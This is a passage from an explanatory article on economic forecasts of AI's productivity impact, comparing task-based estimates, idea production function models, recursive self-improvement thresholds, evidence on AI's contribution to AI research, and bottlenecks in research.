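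Official statistics can't yet show which forecast is closest. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, American total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. This is evidence against the view that AI is already adding a full percentage point a year, but it is little help in judging the forecasts for 2034, which all allow time for firms to adopt the technology.

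### Why scientific discoveries do not fit the formula

Acemoglu's estimate includes scientific tasks exposed to AI, such as writing academic papers about climate research. But his formula counts faster research only as a saving in research costs. If AI helped a laboratory discover a much better battery, the estimate would include the hours the chemists saved but not the value of the battery.

The formula assigns no value to the battery because nobody was making it before, so the saving is multiplied by a GDP share of zero. Acemoglu's model can represent new products by lengthening the list of tasks, but his estimate leaves them out. Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that avoids listing tasks. They assumed that AI will raise productivity growth as much as earlier technologies did. Matching electricity in 1920s Europe would add 1.3 percentage points a year, and matching computers in the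 United States around 2000 would add 0.8. Both figures exceed their central task-based estimate, perhaps partly because growth in those periods included the value of new products. The weakness of this method is that AI may not resemble either technology.

Discoveries can also change the economy's growth rate, but the formula estimates only a change in the level of output. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from automating ordinary work to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, but they expect AI's help in producing ideas to raise the growth rate permanently. They compare this help to calculus, which made large advances in physics possible, and to better lenses, which revealed microbes. They write that the size and timing of the effect are very uncertain. Whether it would be permanent depends on how research turns into ideas.

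The formula also becomes less reliable as changes get larger. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that Hulten's theorem is generally accurate only for small changes. They compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of about 4 percent of American GDP, so the theorem predicts that an equal fall in productivity in either would reduce output equally. But shoppers can go to another store, while almost every business needs electricity. When they corrected for this in the 1970s oil shocks, the estimated loss of world output rose from 0.23 to 0.61 percent.

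When productivity improves, the direction of the error depends on how easily people can switch to whatever has become cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others. If it is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and people shift towards the cheaper one. The table shows how much total output rises when productivity improves in a task that makes up 4 percent of GDP. It uses the simplest version of Baqaee and Farhi's model, in which workers can move freely between tasks.

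| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity in the task rises 10% | Productivity in the task rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.37% | 5.7% |
| 1 (Hulten's theorem is exact) | 0.38% | 9.6% |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.40% | 36% |

The elasticity hardly matters for the small improvement, but for the tenfold improvement it makes the largest result more than six times the smallest. Acemoglu's savings are small enough for the approximation to work well. He also takes the elasticity between tasks to be 0.5, so in his model a huge improvement in one task would achieve less than the theorem predicts. This problem therefore doesn't show that his estimate is too low, but it does mean that nobody can extend the formula to a revolutionary advance just by putting in a bigger number.

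A productivity gain and a cost saving are almost the same number when both are small, but when they are large, using one in place of the other can greatly change an estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 language models or no AI, and found that each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Projecting further progress, Merali assumed a productivity gain of 175 percent on 19.9 percent of tasks. Multiplying these figures by labour's 57 percent share of costs gives a gain of about 20 percent for the whole economy over ten years. But a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs only 64 percent less time for each task, and using that saving in the calculation gives about 7 percent.

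### One research task counted in two ways

Suppose a hypothetical country spends 3 percent of its GDP on research, a third of which pays people to analyse data, and AI then halves the cost of that analysis.

In the task-based model, the affected task is 1 percent of GDP and the saving is 50 percent, so TFP rises once, by 0.5 percent. To get this gain, the country has to do the same amount of research with fewer people and move the rest to other work.

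The country could instead keep spending 3 percent of GDP on research. Projects that used to cost 3 units now cost 2.5, so the same budget pays for 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 times as many, or 20 percent more research every year for as long as the country keeps up the spending. At first it produces no more goods and services than before, because it has put the whole saving into research.

The eventual gain depends on how many useful ideas the extra research produces and how much they raise productivity. Economists describe the relationship between research and new ideas with an idea production function. Depending on the function's form, 20 percent more research could add less than 0.5 percent to total factor productivity within ten years, or many times more over a longer period.

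### The case for a partial estimate

Acemoglu defends his approach by arguing that "a simple framework can discipline our thinking and forecasts". Anyone who thinks his 0.66 percent estimate is too low has to say which input is wrong and by how much, as Aghion and Bunel did. This is an advantage over a forecast like Goldman Sachs's 7 percent if readers can't tell which assumption produced that number.

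Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, acknowledged in *Fortune* that there was "a huge degree of uncertainty" about the inputs. He wrote that AI might soon affect far more than 4.6 percent of tasks, though he didn't expect it to.

Better data on customer service or report writing could correct Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent, but would be almost no help in estimating the chance of a major discovery, which his formula leaves out. To include science, he would have needed to estimate how much AI speeds up research and how much growth the extra research brings. Growth economists have argued about the second question for more than thirty years.

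## Models of research as the production of ideas

The idea production function, which Paul Romer and Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, is the standard tool for estimating how much growth extra research brings. Economists who expect little from AI and those who expect explosive growth can both use it, because its results depend on the inputs chosen. AI's help with research adds less than 1 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 under one set of inputs, while growth becomes infinite within six years under another.

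### The equation and its symbols

In its usual form the function is

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

*A* is the stock of ideas. Economists infer it from productivity instead of counting ideas, so a doubling of ideas means people can produce twice as much with the same resources. On this measure, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds nothing until someone finds a practical use for it. *R* is research input, including scientists, equipment and computing. The constant ν (nu) converts the units and cancels out when economists compare two paths.

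The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster new ideas arrive when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the amount of research doubles the rate of new ideas. λ may well be lower than 1, because laboratories duplicate each other's work and race for the same discoveries. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as much research to double the rate.

The last symbol, φ (phi), describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Old ideas can help, as calculus helped physics, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first, leaving harder ones for later. If φ were 1, as in Romer's model, a permanent rise in research would permanently raise the growth rate. Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American researchers had grown several-fold since 1950 while productivity growth had not accelerated. He concluded that φ is below 1, so each further percentage gain takes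 more research than the one before.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much more research is needed to sustain growth. They found, for example, that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated 1 − φ at 3.1, assuming λ = 1. At that value, an economy that has become twice as productive needs almost nine times (2^3.1) as much research to keep growing at the same rate. Research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep productivity growing by 1 percent a year.

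Korinek and colleagues convert this estimate to 2.86, because they measure ideas by their effect on workers' productivity and research by the goods it uses up. The ratio λ/(1 − φ), which gives the long-run effect of research on ideas, is then 1/2.86, or about 0.35. Permanently doubling research input, relative to the path it would have followed, eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by 2^0.35, an increase of about 27 percent. The growth rate then returns to its old value, so this is a level effect, but it happens slowly and can look like faster growth for decades.

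From historical growth rates we can estimate the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, but not the two values separately. The same record fits λ = 1 with 1 − φ = 2.86, or λ = 0.5 with 1 − φ = 1.43. Both pairs give the same long-run result but very different results for the first ten years.

### A small effect by 2030

Korinek and colleagues include the function in a model of the whole economy. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Research receives the same share of GDP in both cases, so research input is also 32 percent higher. The paper uses logarithms, in which a 32 percent increase is 0.28, and multiplying this by 0.35 gives a stock of ideas about 10 percent larger in the long run.

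By 2030, however, it is only 0.6 percent larger, because most of the extra research money arrives after 2027 and ideas accumulate slowly even with funding. Measured TFP rises by even less, a little under 0.4 percent, because ideas in this model raise the productivity of labour, which accounts for only 60 percent of costs. In the same scenario, performing existing tasks more cheaply raises TFP by about 13 percent, according to the paper's formula. Even economists who include science in their models can therefore conclude that it hardly matters for a short forecast.

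Korinek and colleagues call their result on innovation surprising and say it is probably a lower bound. Their model stops at 2030 and leaves out important feedback between research and automation. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI or automate more work. The scenarios fix in advance how good AI becomes, so any gain from AI improving itself is already in the assumptions.

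The model probably also understates the direct help that AI gives scientists. In the model, AI increases research only by making the whole economy richer, so a laboratory gains no more than an average business. But research involves more reading, calculation and programming than most work, and those are the tasks that AI affects in these scenarios. A laboratory should therefore gain more, unless its experiments limit its progress.

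### Ten times the research for ten years

A simple calculation shows what would happen if AI raised research input by much more than 32 percent. It is an illustration, not a forecast from any of these papers. Suppose AI multiplies research input at once by a factor *x* and keeps it that far above its old path. Let X = x^λ, let *g* be the old growth rate of ideas and let *t* be the number of years since the change. Then

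u(t) = X − (X − 1) × e^(−(1−φ)gt)

lead over the old path = ln(u) ÷ (1 − φ)

The lead is expressed as a logarithm, so dividing it by *g* converts it to years of normal progress. At the start, *u* equals 1 and there is no lead. New ideas then arrive X times as fast as before, but the pace falls as the remaining ideas become harder to find. Eventually *u* approaches X and the lead stops growing.

The table takes *g* as 1 percent a year and λ/(1 − φ) as 0.35.

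| Research input | Years of normal progress in ten years, λ = 1 | The same, λ = 0.5 | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 11.7 | 10.9 | 6 years |
| 2 times | 18 | 14 | 24 years |
| 10 times | 51 | 28 | 81 years |

The first row applies to the hypothetical country that used the money AI saved on data analysis to do 20 percent more research. After ten years its TFP would be 1.7 percent higher if λ is 1, or 0.9 percent higher if λ is 0.5. Both gains are larger than the 0.5 percent it could have had by saving the money, but the country would have to wait several years for them. After ten years, the research would have raised TFP by less than saving the money only if λ were below about 0.28.

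With ten times the research and λ = 1, productivity growth jumps from 1 to 10 percent a year, then falls to about 3 percent by the tenth year. This adds up to 51 years of normal progress in a decade, just inside Amodei's forecast that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. With λ = 0.5, the same tenfold increase in research raises growth to only 3.2 percent at first, and reaching 50 years of progress within the decade would take about a 46-fold increase. Nobody knows which value of λ is closer to the true one for research done by AI.

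The other assumptions matter less. If ideas normally grow by 1.67 percent a year, the rate that Korinek and colleagues use, the 51 and 28 years become 41 and 26. But the example optimistically assumes that every part of research, including experiments and clinical trials, grows tenfold on the first day, and that industry uses each new idea immediately. Under those assumptions, TFP ends the decade 51 percent above its old path with λ = 1 and 19 percent above it with λ = 0.5. Both figures are far above the 0.66 percent that Acemoglu estimated from existing tasks, so a much smaller speedup of research would still change his total.

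### When new ideas bring more research

So far we have assumed that AI increases the amount of research once, from outside the equation. If AI also does research on AI, its discoveries can increase the amount of research further. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers look for still better algorithms.

Suppose AI has fully automated this work and the number of chips is fixed. Research input *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, which now stands for the efficiency of the algorithms. Putting *A* in place of *R* in the idea production function gives

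growth rate = constant × A^(λ + φ − 1)

If λ is greater than 1 − φ, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the algorithms improve. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. An explosion therefore requires the ratio λ/(1 − φ) to exceed 1. Across the whole economy the ratio is about 0.35, far too low, but for AI research it seems to be much higher. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the research effort behind it has grown at about the same rate. That gives a ratio of about 1, which is the threshold for an explosion.

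Small errors then have enormous consequences. Suppose algorithms start by tripling in efficiency each year and 1 − φ equals 1. If λ is 1.1, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine years. If λ is 0.9, growth slows, and by the tenth year efficiency is rising only 1.7-fold a year. No data on AI research are good enough to tell 0.9 from 1.1. (These numbers are again only an illustration.)

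Economists call the point at which such an equation reaches infinity a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so a predicted singularity means growth would become very fast before something outside the model stopped it.

Anton Korinek, first author of the paper with the 0.6 percent result, also co-wrote the best-known recent paper that models a singularity, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In its model, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are stronger than the drag from ideas becoming harder to find.

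The calculation behind this condition starts with a table of elasticities, each giving the percentage by which one sector's rate of improvement rises when its own or another sector's technology improves by 1 percent. Growth is explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software has an elasticity of 0.8 to itself and chips have an elasticity of 0.5 to themselves. Neither sector would grow explosively alone. But if each also responds to the other with an elasticity of 0.4, the eigenvalue is 1.08 and growth is explosive, which a study of only one field can miss.

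In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They describe the simulation as simple and calibrated it to recent trends in AI progress. They also found that the result still holds with bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated from the start, and the paper does not predict when that will happen. If it happened in 2030, the six years would end in 2036, after Acemoglu's period.

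The two papers Korinek worked on are consistent with each other, because the one with the 0.6 percent result leaves out the feedback loops that drive the other's result. Readers who see only one of the headline numbers could easily mistake it for the consensus among economists on AI and science.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the wider literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They found that if machines could do all the work of making goods, including making more machines, growth would speed up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. But automating research alone might accelerate growth or leave it bounded, depending on how well researchers can work in parallel.

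Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has roughly estimated the chance that each feedback loop would sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI research is automated. Its estimates are about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for chip production. These are judgments from qualitative arguments, and the 50 percent for software is consistent with nobody knowing whether the ratio is above or below 1.

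### Limits to doing research in parallel

All these models assume that λ stays the same however much research there is. That may be reasonable when research doubles, but automated research could grow by much larger factors. In the earlier example, a millionfold rise in research would double the productivity of the whole economy in about two hours if λ = 1, or about six weeks if λ = 0.5. Neither is believable, since nobody could build and test a new machine in two hours.

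In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues that the models lack a parameter. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, Trammell reasons, but two teams that discover the same thing have made only one discovery. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful parts, do those parts at the same time and combine the results.

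He proposes that effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, research input or what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing and combining work. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. He thinks that in the past this technology improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. Automation could make parallelization technology the tighter limit instead.

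The result depends on how fast the methods improve. If they improve at least as fast as research input grows, the standard models are right and an explosion can happen. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. So even an AI research ratio well above 1 would not be enough to show whether an explosion will happen.

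More chips would not remove the limit, because some of the calculations in training an AI model need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes faster chips or better methods. A million AI researchers would also each need something useful to do, and they would have to learn from one another's results.

AI systems that do research can share code and complete experimental records instantly, and a new copy doesn't need years of education. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

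*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a related problem with counting researchers. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible and distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing on the tasks it has taken over. Greater efficiency is like adding more students, but AI would need greater capability to do research like Radford's.

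Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he objects mainly to forecasts of its date. He says researchers have barely studied how quickly parallel working improves. He suggests an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time. The results would show when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work. The test would be cheap by AI companies' standards, and researchers would learn more from it about λ at large scales than from another study of the historical record.

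### How much AI research AI now does

Any feedback loop through AI research should appear first inside the companies that build the models. Most of the evidence comes from those companies, and it shows a rapid rise in AI's contribution, though estimates of the size differ.

| Measure | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same as more research |
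| Researchers' own estimates at Anthropic, April 2026 | About 4 times as productive with AI | Probably too high |
| Survey of technical workers by METR | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Also self-reported |
| Choosing the next step in AI research | Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models | Covers single decisions |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing spent running models for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in six months | The starting share is unknown |

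Tom Cunningham of METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, collected these figures with colleagues. Claude Mythos Preview was one of Anthropic's strongest models when the company described it in April 2026.

The code figure is the easiest to misread. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that eight times as much code would more than double a researcher's total output under each of several standard economic models, assuming that each line is as useful as before. In one simple version, research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and the two combine by multiplication, so eight times the code gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times the research. If code has a weight of one third, output exactly doubles. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. The assumption that each line is as useful as before is also a weak point if AI writes longer code than people would.

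Anthropic gives a lower figure for its research as a whole. In its August risk report, the company described the speedup from AI as significant but not yet twofold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The two estimates could both be right, because Kwa estimated the output of a researcher, while the pace of research also depends on how much computing the company has for experiments.

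Public tests show that AI can do more of the work of AI research, but not how much it speeds that work up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic says that such tests cannot measure AI's effect on the speed of AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that most of the tests cover software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as deciding which ideas to pursue.

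Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures that would be more informative, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of people. They also suggest controlled trials that compare people and AI on the same research tasks. Companies could collect several of these figures quite easily but may not want competitors to see them, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

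### Testing whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to test whether AI research is already speeding itself up without more people or computing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI improvement from better algorithms > 1

The return to AI research is the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which they take as 1. They measure the improvement from better algorithms on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, and get about 6.5. So the loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

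To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period. If engineers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9 percent to their productivity. That is below the 15 percent threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. To cross the threshold over those 16 points, engineers would have had to become roughly twelve times as productive.

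The 15 percent threshold is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on how fast AI algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate and use one of them, a threefold improvement each year. The table shows the threshold the same formula gives for each of the others, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
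|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 percent and the loop may already sustain itself, while with the lowest it is far from doing so. The first two rows cover only part of how developers improve a model, so the true threshold is probably below 42 percent. But the published evidence still does not establish whether the loop sustains itself in today's AI research.

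Research effort has probably also grown more than threefold in the past year, given that OpenAI's use of models for coding rose 100-fold. If algorithms did not improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is lower than these figures suggest and the threshold is higher. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9 percent to keep rising as AI becomes more useful, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

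Some gains from algorithms may also depend on larger computers. If a new method helps only very large models, AI could discover many such methods and still make little progress until companies build more data centers. Other gains are limited because, for example, a program that already uses its chips at 50 percent of their capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI research could therefore accelerate for a year or two and then slow down.

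### The missing numbers

The least known quantity in the condition is how much research a company gains when its AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by the degree to which better models can substitute for running more of them. Published estimates imply that this degree of substitution is between 0.15 and 0.3, so the 15 percent threshold requires at least half of all research spending to go to running AI models. The current share is probably much lower, but no company has published it, and the substitution estimates rest on studies from 2023 or earlier.

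Another unknown is how far AI can replace the computing that companies use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If AI researchers need more experiments to be useful, the number of AI researchers can grow much faster than their results. The one attempt to estimate from prices and spending how far AI can replace computing was inconclusive. A company could learn more by giving different teams random amounts of staff and computing, or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

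The most important parameter for science outside AI is how much an improvement in AI research helps other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from broad ones that raise output across the economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it would favour work whose results a computer can check quickly. Algorithms could then improve explosively while medicine and engineering advanced only a little faster.

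Estimates range from 0.6 percent to a singularity mostly because these numbers are missing, along with λ for very large groups of AI researchers. Leaving out science, as Acemoglu does, would matter little if λ were low and better AI did little for other fields. But if AI only doubled the research input to all of science from 2026, with *g* at 1 percent, the illustrative formula would put TFP about 3 to 7 percent above its old path by 2034, roughly five to ten times his whole estimate.

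## Slow steps in research and what they do to a ten-year gain

In the example of a tenfold rise in research, experiments and clinical trials grew as fast as everything else. But real projects include steps that AI can barely shorten, such as growing cells or watching patients for a year. Economists call such a step a bottleneck or a weak link. The gain from AI over ten years depends on how much of research these steps make up and whether researchers can avoid them.

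### Four stages of research

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages, using the example of a team looking for a drug. The team chooses a question, such as how to block a malfunctioning protein. It then needs an idea about what kind of molecule might work, designs for particular molecules, and tests of those molecules. The paper's measure of research productivity is the product of the four:

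research productivity = choosing questions × generating ideas × designing candidates × testing

AI can help at every stage, though often with people involved. For the first stage, Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of how judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm altered defendants' photographs to make release more likely, and people then described the altered faces as better groomed and fuller. Few researchers would have spotted the link between fuller faces and release by looking at the original photographs.

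So far AI has helped most with design. Oettl attributes to Demis Hassabis three conditions under which AI does best:

- There are too many possible answers to try them all.
- There is a clear way to score an answer.
- There is enough data, or a simulation that can produce it.

The search for a molecule that binds to a known protein meets all three conditions, since chemists could in principle make about 10^60 druglike molecules and can measure how well each one binds. Choosing which disease mechanism to pursue has no such clear score. Clinical trials fail the third condition because no simulation of the human body is good enough to replace them.

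Agrawal and colleagues' formula multiplies the productivities of the stages of research. This makes sense if each stage's productivity is its chance of success, but it can mislead when the problem is time. In the formula, making design ten times as productive makes all of research ten times as productive, however slow testing is. But if each of the four stages takes a year, even instant design only shortens the project from four years to three. Agrawal and colleagues expect slow stages to limit overall productivity, but their formula does not include these delays.

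### Infinite productivity in a third of the economy

Suppose a repair takes three hours, one at a computer and two on site. If AI makes the computer work instant, the repairer can do 1.5 times as many jobs. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and they suppose that half of this, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work that someone could do remotely on a computer. They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at this work.

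The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, total output *Y* follows

1/Y = a/C + b/P

where *C* is the output of cognitive tasks, *P* is the output of all other tasks, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. In a competitive market the other tasks earn a share bY/P of GDP, which here is two-thirds. When *C* becomes infinite, a/C falls to zero and the new output Y′ follows 1/Y′ = b/P. Dividing Y′ by *Y* gives

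Y′/Y = P/(bY) = 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5

So output rises by 50 percent. For any share *s* and any elasticity σ below 1, the formula is

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This calculation keeps *P* fixed, which assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, *P* would also rise by half. The table shows the gain under both assumptions when cognitive work is a third of the economy.

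| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if nobody moves to other work | Gain if everyone moves and is equally good at it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. Some programmers could retrain as nurses or electricians within ten years, but many would not.

Even a 50 percent gain would be very large if it came within a decade. An earlier draft of the paper, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, equated this to about 5 extra percentage points of growth a year (nearer 4 with compounding). A 50 percent gain is more than 40 times the GDP gain implied by Acemoglu's estimate. Weak links rule out infinite output, but AI's effect could still be large.

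The best evidence for a low elasticity of substitution comes from computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives one person 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, without making anyone 100 million times as productive. An earlier draft reports that the share of American income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as its price fell that its share would have risen.

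Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.3 in their March 2026 version, and Jones appears to use a lower one in later work. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a calculation from the published version of Jones's essay in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

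### How fast the weak links might disappear

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. In their model, better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research produces still better machines. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the gain comes only after the switch, as machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared.

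The table shows the two main simulations in the March version. Both assume that people become 0.5 percent better at each task every year.

| | Past trends continue | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth in 2040 | Just over 2% | 9.6% |
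| Income per person in 2040, compared with the old trend | 3% higher | 2.4 times as high |

In the slower simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the faster one, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even this explosion takes decades, because it can't happen until the last weak links are automated.

The slower simulation's estimate of income in 2060 has changed between versions, from 19 percent above trend in January to 13 percent in March and 15 percent in Jones's slides from May. In the slides, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040. The record of past automation is a bigger source of uncertainty. Jones and Tonetti built it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If the true rate of automation were half what the tool reported, the minimum lead of machines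 over people in the slower simulation would fall from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year.

Critics think the model makes automation arrive too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, and that growth will therefore reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The elasticity would then matter much less, since the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour. The post also argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others, and that the paper's data end too early to show the effect.

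The critics have a strong case on cognitive work. At 1.7 percent a year, the average since 1950, firms would automate only about 8 percent of people's remaining tasks in five years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Models can finish a day's programming on their own, which makes the historical average look too slow for that kind of work. The forecast for robots is less well supported because it mostly extends the trend in computer tasks to physical ones.

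Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out two things that would speed up growth. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, although companies have a strong reason to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate stock of ideas about AI, so AI cannot improve itself faster than the rest of technology improves. Coey acknowledges that proposing these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

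Others doubt that the bottlenecks are strong. Matthew Barnett has argued that work people can do remotely substitutes easily for other work. If so, a large increase in such work could greatly raise output. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that an elasticity of substitution measured for the whole economy cannot show whether the economy contains a bottleneck, because an average over many easily replaced tasks can hide one that is hard to replace.

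### Bottlenecks inside research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by the Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones, applies the same reasoning to a laboratory's budget. About a third of research spending goes to equipment, buildings and materials, and most of the rest pays people. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good machines would make research 2.25 times as fast if they did only the tasks that machines already do. This matches the 125 percent gain in the earlier table because laboratories can move money to the steps that remain. AI can't replace a telescope or a building, and if it improved only half of the machine tasks, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

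Automating work that people do now makes a much larger difference. The table shows the maximum speedup when machines are infinitely good at every task they do.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do, however clever it is. If AI took over 80 percent, machines would need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now.

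These figures depend on the elasticity of 0.5. Benjamin Jones bases it partly on an earlier study of teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found a value of about 0.5 in the typical field. But that study compared teams of different people, and AI may combine with people differently. He also points to his own field, economics, where computers do calculations in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, but understanding of the economy has improved far more slowly.

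Faster research in one field can also meet a second bottleneck in the economy. If AI made software research ten times as fast and left construction and medicine almost unchanged, those slow industries would hold back total growth. But Benjamin Jones notes that much smaller speedups would still matter. He compares productivity growth of 1.8 percent a year with 2.6 percent. At the higher rate, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years. After ten years, productivity would be about 8 percent higher than at the lower rate, roughly twelve times the gain Acemoglu estimates.

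### Mathematics and software

Mathematics and software have far fewer physical steps. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests without waiting for cells to grow, so an AI system can try an answer, find the error and try again thousands of times. Oettl uses this to explain why AI has advanced so quickly in software. His slides cite METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months.

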